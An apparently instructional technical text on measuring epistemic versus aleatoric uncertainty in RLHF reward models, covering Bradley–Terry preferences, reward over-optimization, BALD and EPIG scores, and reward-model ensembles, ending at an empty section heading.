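# Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty in learned reward models

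## What a reward model can be uncertain about

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, meant to track how good people would find that response. Developers of language models train reward models because much of what people want from an answer, such as tact or a sensible length, is hard to write down as a rule, whereas most people can look at two answers and pick the better one. The developers then tune the language model to increase the reward its responses receive. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

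A reward model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little relevant training data, so more labels help. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from people giving different answers to the same question, and it remains however many people a developer asks. The two are hard to tell apart in a trained network.

### From comparisons to a score

The data are comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and one person's choice between them. Developers usually start from an existing language model. In the standard design, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, the language model computes a vector (the embedding) at the end of the prompt and response, and a small added linear layer (the reward head) turns this vector into a single number.

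What links the number to people's choices is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every response has a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers it to a rival is its share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as e^r gives the form in common use:

p = σ(r − r′), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r and r′ are the rewards of the two responses, σ is the logistic function, and the difference r − r′ is the reward margin. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance that the first response is preferred, a margin of 1 means about 73%, and a margin of 3 means about 95%. Adding 10 to every reward changes no prediction, because the predictions depend only on the margin.

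Training adjusts the network's parameters to make the observed choices probable. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), the cross-entropy between the label and the predicted probability. A margin of 3 in the right direction costs about 0.05, and the same margin in the wrong direction costs about 3.05. If many people judge the same comparison and a share q of them choose the first response, the average loss is

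−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = q. In other words, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, the loss pulls the predicted win rate towards the win rate in the data. A 70–30 split pulls the margin to about 0.85, and an even split pulls it to zero.

The Bradley–Terry model treats the reward as a fixed number, so the only randomness is in which response a person picks. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of uncertainty methods, concludes that under this assumption any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic and all aleatoric uncertainty is in the label. Some methods drop the assumption and treat the reward itself as random.

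### What the score is for, and how it fails

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. The language model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model's own parameters (in this role it is called the policy) so that its responses score higher. Left alone, this process tends to wander into strange text, so developers subtract a penalty for distance from the starting point:

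maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the new policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In practice, developers subtract the penalty from the reward, which becomes r(x, y) − β(log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)), as *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes. A response that is e times more likely under π than under π_ref therefore loses β points. Recent training recipes also reward answers that a program can check. Developers still use reward models for tasks without an answer key. The last stage of training for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, combined reward models with program-checked rewards.

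Neither use is safe with unlimited optimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgement because human labels were too expensive. Its score is the "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons it had labelled, then optimized against the smaller models. The gold reward rose at first and later fell while the smaller model's own score kept rising, a pattern called over-optimization. For best-of-n, the gold reward followed d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty weight). The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 nats when choosing among 1,000 responses and about 10 when choosing among 60,000.

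In that experiment, the gold model always marked the response with the higher gold score as preferred, so the labels contained no disagreement. Over-optimization still appeared, which shows that errors in what the smaller model has learned are enough to cause it. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, in which the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise. Choosing the response with the highest learned reward then partly selects for favorable noise, and with normal distributions the true gain is only a fraction Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(noise)) of the apparent gain. This explains why the true reward rises less than the learned reward, but not why it can fall. Another plausible cause is error that grows as responses move away from the training data.

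More comparisons help, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed that in a simplified model the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. They then trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold reward followed √log M closely. Over that range, a 500-fold increase in M raises √log M by about 40%. The relationship also held, with a slightly looser fit, when they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them.

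The KL penalty discourages distance from the initial policy whether or not the reward model is reliable at that distance. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it worked much like stopping training early, and the gold reward at a given divergence was no better with the penalty than without it. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, add that it may limit performance on tasks unlike those of pre-training. A penalty on the reward model's epistemic uncertainty would be better targeted, if that uncertainty could be measured.

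### Two predictions of 50%

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on English-language chat and then runs it on two comparisons. The first prompt is a question about inheritance law written in Icelandic, and the training data contain nothing like it. The second asks how photosynthesis works, and its two responses are a paragraph and a page long. Thousands of people have judged this second comparison and split evenly. For both comparisons, the model returns a margin of zero, which corresponds to a 50% probability that the first response is preferred.

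The Icelandic prediction reflects epistemic uncertainty. A few hundred labels from Icelandic speakers might well move it to 90%, or to 10%. The photosynthesis prediction reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and it is already correct: half of people do prefer the page, and the next person's answer will be as hard to guess after ten thousand labels as after one thousand. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, give a neat pair of the same kind. Someone with no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails, but a dictionary settles only the question about the word. (It means head.)

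A single trained reward model cannot separate the two cases, because it outputs only a reward and both cases produce the same margin. Thousands of evenly split labels push the photosynthesis margin to zero, while the Icelandic margin is whatever the parameters happen to produce on unfamiliar text. With no labels to constrain it, the Icelandic margin could equally have been 3, which would give a baseless prediction of 95%. A prediction near 50% is therefore not a reliable sign of ignorance.

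The labels do contain the missing information. If the margin of one comparison were a free parameter, its standard error after n evenly split labels would be about 2/√n. Four labels give a standard error of 1, which leaves win rates from roughly 12% to 88% plausible. Four thousand labels narrow the range to between 48% and 52%. This difference appears in how sharply the loss rises around its minimum, which ordinary training does not record because it only finds the parameters with the lowest loss.

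Averaging over many candidate models still does not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over its posterior, the probability distribution over the parameters after seeing the data. But as Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out, someone who thinks every possible bias of a coin is equally likely predicts heads with probability 1/2, and so does someone certain that the coin is fair. To tell these two cases apart, one has to look at the whole distribution over the coin's bias, not only its mean.

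The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that a reward model trained on pooled preferences cannot distinguish cases where all annotators agree from cases where they split evenly. Taken literally, this is too strong, since agreement drives up the margin between the two responses' rewards and an even split drives it to zero. But pooled training does hide the reason for a zero margin, which could be that the model has not learned which response people prefer, that everyone is indifferent, or that two camps firmly disagree.

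### Irreducible, given what?

When labels are split because people fall into two camps, whether the noise is irreducible depends on what the model's input includes. Suppose that half the people who judged the photosynthesis answers are biologists, who choose the page 95% of the time, and half are schoolchildren, who choose the paragraph 95% of the time. Their pooled answers look like tosses of a fair coin, and more pooled labels will never change that. If the input also records which group each person belongs to, the model can learn that each group picks its preferred answer 95% of the time, which removes most of the apparent noise. If everyone had been indifferent between the two answers, the extra field would have made no difference.

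Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, make the point with a die. A roll is random given the variables at hand, but it would be deterministic if someone could measure every relevant physical quantity. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that describing each case in more detail generally raises epistemic uncertainty as it lowers aleatoric uncertainty, because the richer model needs more data to fit. In the earlier preference example, the model must now learn two patterns from half the labels each. *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both uncertainties in classifiers, recommends collecting more samples to reduce epistemic uncertainty and measuring more features per sample to reduce aleatoric uncertainty. However, more features reduce aleatoric uncertainty only on average. For example, a property sale may look nearly impossible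 from the recorded features but become uncertain once the record adds that the property is a Park Avenue penthouse.

Some researchers conclude that the field should drop the terms. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the field uses them for several different quantities, and that a split into reducible and irreducible parts is well defined only after one specifies the loss, the learning method and the way new data arrive. The criticism is fair, but the terms remain usable if each keeps one meaning. Aleatoric uncertainty is then the spread of human answers that remains however many labels *of the same kind* a developer collects, and epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty that more data would remove, if the data are of a kind the model can use.

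However, one source of error doesn't fit neatly into either the epistemic or the aleatoric category. Bradley–Terry gives each response a single number, so it cannot represent people who on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. More labels cannot fix this. Hüllermeier and Waegeman classify errors that come from the choice of model as epistemic uncertainty, but concede that they are very hard to quantify and that most methods assume they don't exist.

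### Why the difference matters

Gleave and Irving estimate that labeling 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work. A label for a question about Icelandic law teaches the model something new, while another label for the photosynthesis answers repeats a known result. A developer who selects the comparisons with predictions nearest 50% will collect many labels of both kinds. If some comparisons are much more disputed than others, as Gleave and Irving believe was true of their data on summaries, the disputed ones can far outnumber the informative ones among those selected.

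The same confusion undermines a penalty on uncertain rewards. The penalty is meant to keep the policy away from regions where the reward model has no basis for its scores, because optimization exploits those scores. If the penalty also applies to questions people disagree about, it steers the policy away from matters of taste, where the reward model may predict the average opinion exactly.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) departs from that conclusion and deliberately discounts for both kinds of uncertainty, combining the disagreement among several learned value estimates with the spread of human annotations. Its argument assumes that the error in the reward is bounded by a function of the two uncertainties. That is reasonable where people disagree because the reward leaves something out, but much less so where they merely like different things.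 Either way, a developer who wants to be cautious about contested questions has reason to set that caution separately from caution about unfamiliar ones, which requires measuring the two uncertainties separately.

Asking a person also works differently in the two cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends conservative behaviour or human review when preferences are uncertain. Its example is a system that proposes a new network route and asks the operator to confirm it. The operator's answer is useful even if other people would disagree, because the operator's preference is the one that counts. Asking another anonymous annotator about photosynthesis would only add one more vote to evenly divided labels.

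The source of a system's uncertainty may be irrelevant if the system must choose at once and can neither decline nor learn more. Hüllermeier and Waegeman attribute this argument to many Bayesians. The source can matter in training and labelling, because the developer can hold back or gather more information.

To separate the two uncertainties, a technique needs a set of plausible reward functions, rather than a single best one, and a score that turns the set into a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Gleave and Irving note that many parameter settings usually fit the same comparisons about equally well but may disagree on new inputs. Five such functions might give 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% for the Icelandic comparison, and five numbers between 49% and 51% for the photosynthesis one. The score could be the variance of those predictions or a quantity built from their entropy. Because Bradley–Terry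 ignores added constants, two reward functions can differ by 10 points on every response and still agree about every comparison, so a score computed from raw rewards can indicate a large disagreement where there is none.

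## Variance, entropy and the BALD score

Suppose a developer has K plausible reward models, such as the members of an ensemble. For a new comparison, model k gives a reward margin, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a probability p_k that a person will choose the first response. Let Y be the next person's answer, 1 for the first response and 0 for the second. Researchers usually divide the uncertainty about Y by splitting either Y's variance or its entropy. *RewardUQ* sets out both splits for preference labels.

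### Splitting the variance

Nobody knows which of the models is right, so p is itself a random quantity. One can picture the next answer as the result of two steps: draw a model from the posterior, then toss a coin that lands on 1 with that model's probability p. The overall chance of a 1 is the mean of p, written p̄, and a quantity that is 1 with probability p̄ and otherwise 0 has variance p̄(1 − p̄). Now take the spread of p between models and the average variance of the coin toss within a model:

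Var[p] = E[p²] − p̄²

E[p(1 − p)] = p̄ − E[p²]

Adding the two lines cancels E[p²] and leaves

Var(Y) = p̄(1 − p̄) = Var[p] + E[p(1 − p)]

Var[p] is the epistemic part. It is zero when all the models predict the same probability, whatever that probability is. E[p(1 − p)] is the aleatoric part, the variance that would remain on average if the right model were known. It is zero only when every model predicts a probability of 0 or 1.

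The developer estimates the terms by replacing each expectation with an average over the K models. Dividing by K, rather than by the K − 1 of the usual sample variance, keeps the sum exact but biases the estimate of Var[p]. If the models are independent draws from the posterior, the estimate is on average (K − 1)/K of the true value, or a fifth too low with five models.

### Splitting the entropy

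Entropy measures how hard an answer is to guess. For a yes-or-no answer with probability p it is

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit at 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and zero at certainty. Writing θ for the parameters of the reward model, the split is

h(p̄) = I(Y; θ) + E[h(p)]

The left side is the total uncertainty. E[h(p)] is the average entropy within a model and serves as the aleatoric part. I(Y; θ) is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, which is the expected fall in uncertainty about the answer on learning the right parameters. It also equals the average KL divergence from each model's prediction to the mean prediction, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when the models agree. With K models the estimate is

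I ≈ h((1/K) Σ p_k) − (1/K) Σ h(p_k)

The BALD estimate is the entropy of the average probability minus the average of the separate entropies. Because h is concave, this estimate also tends to be too low when K is small.

The table applies both splits to five sets of predictions. Each set has a mean of 50%, so the total is always 1 bit of entropy or a variance of 0.25.

| Predictions of the models | Mutual information (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Var[p] | E[p(1 − p)] |
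|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half 0.9, half 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Half 1, half 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The five evenly spaced predictions come from the Icelandic comparison. The photosynthesis comparison, with predictions between 49% and 51%, has a mutual information of about 0.0001 bits, so it nearly matches the top row.

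*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) explains why there is both a variance split and an entropy split. Suppose a forecaster states a probability for Y and receives a penalty that depends on the answer. The total uncertainty is the smallest expected penalty the forecaster can achieve, the aleatoric part is the expected penalty if the forecaster first learns the true p, and the epistemic part is the difference. A squared-error penalty gives the variance split, and a logarithmic penalty gives the entropy split. Reward models train on the logarithmic loss, so entropy is the natural match, though variance can also be used.

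The choice between variance and mutual information makes little difference near 50% but more towards the extremes. When the models differ only slightly, the mutual information is approximately Var[p] / (2 ln 2 · p̄(1 − p̄)), where p̄ is their mean probability, so the same variance gives a higher mutual information when p̄ is close to 0 or 1. For example, two models at 45% and 55% have the same variance as two at 85% and 95% (0.0025), but the mutual information is 0.007 bits for the first pair and 0.021 bits for the second.

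### Where BALD comes from

The mutual information is better known in machine learning as the BALD score, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced the name. They wanted a rule for choosing which question to put to people next, and started from an aim that dates back to the 1950s: pick the question x whose answer y is expected to reduce the entropy of the parameters most. Given the data D collected so far, the score for a question is

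H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | y, x, D]

This is awkward to compute. The entropy of a distribution over millions of parameters is usually intractable, and Houlsby and colleagues worked with Gaussian processes, which have infinitely many parameters, so the expression is not well defined for them. The calculation also requires a new posterior for every possible answer to every candidate question. Choosing a single question from 10,000 candidate comparisons, each with two possible answers, would take 20,000 posterior updates.

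The way out is that mutual information is symmetric. The joint entropy of y and θ is H(θ) + H(y | θ), but it is also H(y) + H(θ | y). Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

H(θ) − H(θ | y) = H(y) − H(y | θ)

so the score above equals

H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ]

Every entropy is now that of a single yes-or-no answer, and only the current posterior is needed. The score is high when the averaged prediction is uncertain but the individual models are confident, which can happen only if they are confident of different answers. This is the "disagreement" in BALD's name. Houlsby and colleagues contrast this with maximizing total entropy alone, which in classification can lead to repeated questions in regions where the answers are noisy.

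Preference learning needed one more step. Houlsby and colleagues assumed that each item has a hidden value f and that a person prefers u to v with a probability that depends only on f(u) − f(v). They defined g(u, v) = f(u) − f(v) and treated g as the unknown function, which turns preference learning into ordinary yes-or-no classification of pairs. Here g is the reward margin. Their formula for the probability used the normal distribution's cumulative curve instead of the logistic one, which has a similar shape and allows a closed-form approximation. If the posterior for the margin is normal with mean μ and variance s², the BALD score is approximately

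h(Φ(μ/√(s² + 1))) − C · exp(−μ² / (2(s² + C²))) / √(s² + C²)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and C = √(π ln 2 / 2) ≈ 1.04. With μ = 0 the score is 0.28 bits for a standard deviation of 1 and 0.67 bits for a standard deviation of 3. So a developer who has a mean and a variance for the margin does not need to sample models at all.

### Disagreement about rewards and about choices

All of these scores measure disagreement about probabilities, but many methods take the variance of the rewards across models instead, which can give very different results. Suppose one model gives a comparison a margin of 4 and another gives it a margin of 8. These margins correspond to probabilities of 98.2% and 99.97%, and the BALD score is 0.008 bits. Margins of −1 and 1 are only half as far apart, but they correspond to 27% and 73% and give a score of 0.16 bits, twenty times as much.

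Training only weakly constrains large margins. For a label that agrees with the models, the loss is 0.018 at a margin of 4 and 0.0003 at a margin of 8. Increasing the margin from 4 to 8 barely reduces the loss, so models that fit the data equally well can assign very different margins to the same comparison. Both models still predict the same answer, so the BALD score is low and another human label would add little information. But reinforcement learning trains the policy on the reward itself, where the difference in margin matters. With a KL penalty weight β of 0.1, four extra points of reward offset the penalty for a 40-nat increase in the log-probability of a response. A low BALD score therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward is safe to optimize.

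The variance of raw rewards across models is also flawed, because it includes differences in an arbitrary constant. Under Bradley–Terry, adding a constant to all of a model's rewards doesn't change its predictions. The constant can differ between prompts, since comparisons are always between responses to the same prompt. Suppose one model gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 12 and 11. Both models predict a 73% chance that a person prefers the first response, yet the sample standard deviation of each response's reward across the two models is 7.1.

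*RewardUQ* calculates an upper limit for the probability from the highest plausible reward for one response and the lowest for the other, and a lower limit from the reverse. With reward limits one standard deviation above and below the mean, the probability range in this example runs from practically 0% to practically 100%, even though the two models agree perfectly.

A constant shared by all responses to a prompt shrinks the differences between their penalties if it varies between models. Suppose the constants have a standard deviation of 5 across models, and two responses have independent disagreement of their own with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The combined standard deviations are √26 ≈ 5.1 and √34 ≈ 5.8, so the less reliable response receives an extra penalty of 0.7, instead of the 2 it would receive without the constants.

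The remedy in *RewardUQ*, which credits it to earlier work by Eisenstein and colleagues, is a centring penalty. Training adds the following term to each model's loss, averaged over the comparisons:

γ · (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

Here y⁺ is the response the person chose, y⁻ is the other response, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding a constant c to both rewards changes their sum by 2c but does not change the margin, so the penalty can fix the constant without affecting the prediction. In the example, both models would move to rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, and their disagreement would disappear. *RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

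The penalty has to stay weak if the same response appears in several comparisons. For example, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 for three responses average zero, but neighbouring pairs add up to 1 and −1, and a strong penalty would shrink the real margins to reduce those sums. The penalty also acts only on the training comparisons, so the constants may still differ on an unfamiliar prompt. If the developer needs a score for a pair of responses, it is simpler to take the variance of the margin, because the constants cancel exactly.

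### Ignorance or divergence

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) doubt that mutual information measures ignorance at all. They list properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have and show that mutual information lacks several of them. The last two rows of the table show the most striking case. A learner who considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely seems to know nothing, but has a mutual information of only 0.28 bits. A learner who is sure that the probability is either 0 or 1, but does not know which, has the maximum of 1 bit. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures how far the hypotheses diverge from their average.

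The ranking correctly reflects the expected information gain from a label. In the uniform case, learning the true p would still leave an average of 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the next answer, so the expected gain is 0.28 bits. In the other case, a single label would reveal p. This ranking suits a developer choosing which prompts to label, but 0.28 bits looks mild and may mislead one who wants a warning that the model has no information about a prompt. Switching to variance does not help, because Sale and colleagues show that its epistemic part is not largest for the uniform belief either, though they note that statisticians dispute whether it should be.

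Another criticism of mutual information is that it changes when a belief moves along the scale without changing width. Wimmer and colleagues compare a belief spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 with one spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85, and report mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. Direct calculation gives 0.039 and 0.043, so the effect is small in this example. It is larger near 0 and 1, as we saw with the pairs of models at 45–55% and 85–95%. Variance avoids this problem because shifting every p by the same amount leaves Var[p] unchanged.

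The most practically important objection concerns the aleatoric part. E[h(p)] is an average over the learner's current beliefs, so it only estimates how much people disagree, and the estimate is poor when the learner has little data. For the Icelandic comparison it is 0.74 bits, though no Icelandic speaker has yet given an opinion. If the true preference were 90–10, the correct figure would be 0.47. Wimmer and colleagues observed this problem in image classifiers trained on 1% to 100% of the available data. In three of four cases, the estimated aleatoric uncertainty started high and fell as data accumulated, although the amount of data cannot change how ambiguous the images are. A high aleatoric estimate from a poorly trained reward model is therefore weak evidence that people disagree.

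*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) describes an alternative that avoids averaging. It uses a credal set, which is a set of plausible probabilities with no weights attached. The highest entropy in the set is the total uncertainty, the lowest is the aleatoric part, and the gap between them is the epistemic part. For a learner who can rule nothing out, the set runs from 0 to 1 and the full one bit of uncertainty is epistemic, which is the result Wimmer and colleagues want. But the measures depend only on the extremes of the set, so one outlier can change them greatly. If 99 models predict 50% and one predicts 99%, the credal set has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.92 bits, against a BALD score of 0.009. This sensitivity is a serious drawback with neural networks, whose training occasionally goes wrong.

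### What a label would teach

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* criticizes the two-way split for a different reason. If epistemic uncertainty means the uncertainty that unlimited data would remove, then BALD only estimates it, using the model's current beliefs. In the uniform row of the table, unlimited labels would reduce the total uncertainty from 1 bit to h(p), a drop of anything from zero (if people are evenly split) to 1 bit (if they all agree). The BALD score of 0.28 bits is the average drop under the model's beliefs. It is right on average if those beliefs are right, but it can be far off for any particular comparison.

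The paper tests this on models simple enough for exact Bayesian updating and finds large errors when data are few. In some active-learning experiments, total entropy estimated the long-run reduction in uncertainty better than BALD did, yet choosing questions by total entropy worked worse. The paper suggests that this is because an active learner chooses only one label or a small batch at a time, and BALD more closely tracks how much the next label will teach the model about its parameters. The criticism therefore applies to reading a BALD score as the amount of reducible uncertainty, and much less to using it to rank questions.

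Even so, learning about the parameters is not the same as learning something useful. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, construct a case in which a learner wants to predict a function between 0 and 1 but observes it at M points spaced M apart. As M grows, the information about the function grows without limit, and the information about the part of interest shrinks to zero. The authors propose the expected predictive information gain (EPIG) instead:

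EPIG(x) = E_{x*}[I(y; y* | x, x*)]

Here x* is a random input of the kind the model will have to handle, and y* is its label. EPIG is how much learning the label of x is expected to reduce uncertainty about y*. For a reward model, x* could be a comparison between two responses to a typical user's prompt.

To compute EPIG, the developer needs the joint probability of the two answers, which is the average of p_k(y) · p_k(y*) over the models. If two models give 0.9 and 0.1 for a candidate comparison, its BALD score is 0.53 bits, regardless of the target comparison. If the same models also give 0.9 and 0.1 for the target, the two answers match with probability 0.82, and EPIG is 1 − h(0.82) = 0.32 bits. If both models give 0.7 for the target, the candidate's answer gives no information about the target's answer, and EPIG is zero.

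In an artificial classification task with 100,000 unlabelled points, Bickford Smith and colleagues found that BALD did much worse than choosing points at random, because it kept picking remote points that were irrelevant to the task. EPIG did not fail in this way. It also had a large lead when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and the pool contained all ten digits, and it remained ahead when the target inputs came from that same mixed pool. EPIG takes more computation, since with M target inputs the work grows with M × K instead of K. It also requires deciding which inputs matter, which BALD avoids only by treating all information about the parameters as equally valuable.

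### Reducible by which data, and according to whom

Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that mutual information cannot be the same as "the part that more training data removes" if more data means more of the same kind. In the proof, all training inputs are of one kind, and their labels are fair coin tosses. Inputs of a second kind all have the same label, a hidden bit. The mutual information for an input of the second kind stays at 1 bit however many labels of the first kind the learner collects, but one label of the second kind reduces it to zero. Similarly, more English comparisons could leave the mutual information for some questions about Icelandic law unchanged.

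The contradiction disappears if "more data" can include data from other sources, as Young acknowledges. But a high BALD score still does not show whether the developer should collect more labels from the usual source or look for a new one. If one comparison in 10,000 from the usual source is relevant, random sampling would take about 10,000 labels to find one.

A more basic limit is that every score in this section relies on the K models being a fair sample of what the data leave open. If they are not, the score can still be computed, but it is wrong. Young gives an example in which a hidden bit makes the probability of a 1 either 0.9 or 0.1. The true mutual information is 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats, as in the second row of the table. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on many repetitions of the problem, with a fresh hidden bit each time, and computed the score from their predictions.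 It fell from 0.23 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. All eight networks had learned to predict 50%, the single prediction with the lowest loss across the repetitions, so their predictions matched the table's top row instead of the second. Calibration tests would not reveal the mistake, because half of the answers across the repetitions are 1.

An ensemble trained repeatedly on one fixed dataset can give a misleading estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Young shows that for linear models with more parameters than data points, prediction variance is proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights. Doubling that scale therefore quadruples the apparent epistemic uncertainty, even though the data are unchanged.

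## Ensembles of reward models

The most direct way to get K plausible reward models is to train K of them. Their disagreement, measured by Var[p] or the BALD score, then serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

### Why members agree or disagree

Gleave and Irving build their ensemble in the usual way. They copy a pretrained language model several times and give each copy a linear reward head with its own random initial weights. They then train all layers of each copy on human comparisons.

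Where data are plentiful, the labels determine the margin, so the ensemble members should produce similar margins. Elsewhere, the margins still depend on each member's random starting weights. For example, if training changes only the linear layer, the reward is w · z for an embedding z and weights w, and the margin is w · v, where v is the difference between the two responses' embeddings. One comparison contributes a gradient of −(1 − p)v, where p is the predicted probability of the response the person chose. Training therefore changes w only along directions in which the paired training responses differ. If Icelandic text varies in a direction that no training comparison covers, each member keeps its random starting weight in that direction, and the margins on Icelandic comparisons vary between members.

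For linear layers, this argument fails once there is enough data. An embedding of 2,048 numbers has 2,048 independent directions, and 60,000 comparisons will normally vary along all of them, though very slightly along some. With noisy labels, the loss then has a single minimum. Members that train for long enough all reach it and make the same predictions on every input, including Icelandic. Networks with several trainable layers have many minima, so their random initializations have a more lasting effect.

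### Sources of diversity

Developers can also vary the training data between ensemble members. For each member, Gleave and Irving randomly give each comparison a weight of 2 or 0, with equal probability. This is a form of bootstrapping, which means resampling a dataset to see how much the result changes. If only a few labels are relevant to a question, the members train on different ones and may reach different answers.

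Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) point out in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that bootstrapping has no mechanism for uncertainty that does not come from the observed data. If a developer has three labels on a topic and all three favour the longer answer, no resampled dataset will favour the shorter one. Their remedy is to add to each ensemble member a second random network whose weights never change. The trainable network learns to compensate for the fixed one on the training data. Far from that data, training does not force it to compensate, so the fixed networks keep the members' predictions different.

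A penalty that holds each member near its random start has a similar purpose. For reward heads with parameters θ_k and starting values θ_k⁰, *RewardUQ* adds to the loss

(λ/m) · ‖θ_k − θ_k⁰‖²

where m is the number of parameters in the head and λ sets the strength. Strong evidence in the data can still move a parameter, but a parameter that the data barely affect stays where it began.

Random starts and resampling complement each other, as a model with one parameter shows. Suppose the loss is a parabola whose curvature h grows with the number of relevant labels, and the penalty for moving away from the starting value has curvature λ. Each ensemble member's trained parameter is then an average of its starting value and the value that best fits its data, with weights proportional to λ and h. If the starting values have variance 1/λ, they contribute λ/(h + λ)² to the variance of the trained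 parameter. Resampling contributes about h/(h + λ)². The sum is about 1/(h + λ), the variance of the Bayesian posterior.

With λ = 1 and no labels, all of the variance comes from the random starts, so an ensemble that used only resampling would have zero variance. With h = 99, resampling contributes 99% of the variance, so an ensemble that used only random starts would underestimate it by a factor of 100. An ensemble that uses both gives the correct variance in either case, at least for a model this simple.

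### What the variants cost

Reward models are as large as the language models they start from, so researchers have looked for ensemble designs whose members share most of their parameters. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) count the parameters for several designs in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*. The table expresses these counts using the sizes of the language model (M), a linear layer (L), a LoRA adapter (A) and a small multi-layer head (H).

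| Design | Parameters for K members | What all members share |
|---|---|---|
| Full models | K(M + L) | The pretrained starting weights, unless the developer repeats pretraining |
| LoRA adapters with linear heads | M + K(L + A) | The unadapted weights |
| Linear heads on one trained model | M + KL | Everything but the last layer |
| Multi-layer heads on a frozen model | M + KH | The embedding |

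LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and trains a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 17 million numbers, while a correction of rank 8 needs only 65,536. An ensemble of five full copies of a 7-billion-parameter model has 35 billion parameters, whereas five adapters add only a percent or so to a single copy. The adapters save memory but not much computation, since each ensemble member still needs its own pass through the language model.

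Ensembling only the heads takes even less compute, because one forward pass produces the embedding they all use. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of heads on Gemma-2B-IT, a small Google model. The ensemble has 20,480 trainable parameters in total and occupies 9.34 GB on disk, as much as the same model with one head.

An ensemble of heads on a frozen model misses uncertainty about anything the embedding leaves out. If two Icelandic answers have the same embedding, each head gives both the same reward. Every head then predicts a preference probability of exactly 50%, so the BALD score is zero even though nobody has labelled any Icelandic comparisons.

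Ensembles that need less compute have nevertheless done well as rewards to optimize. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* that three linear heads on one trained model resisted over-optimization about as well as three full models of 1.3 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues matched full ensembles with LoRA ensembles in best-of-n selection, but only after training the whole shared model to predict rewards. Subtracting a multiple of the members' standard deviation from their mean reward worked no better than using the mean alone. These gains therefore show that averaging several reward models helps, and averaging can help even when the models' disagreement is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty.

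### An early failure on Reddit summaries

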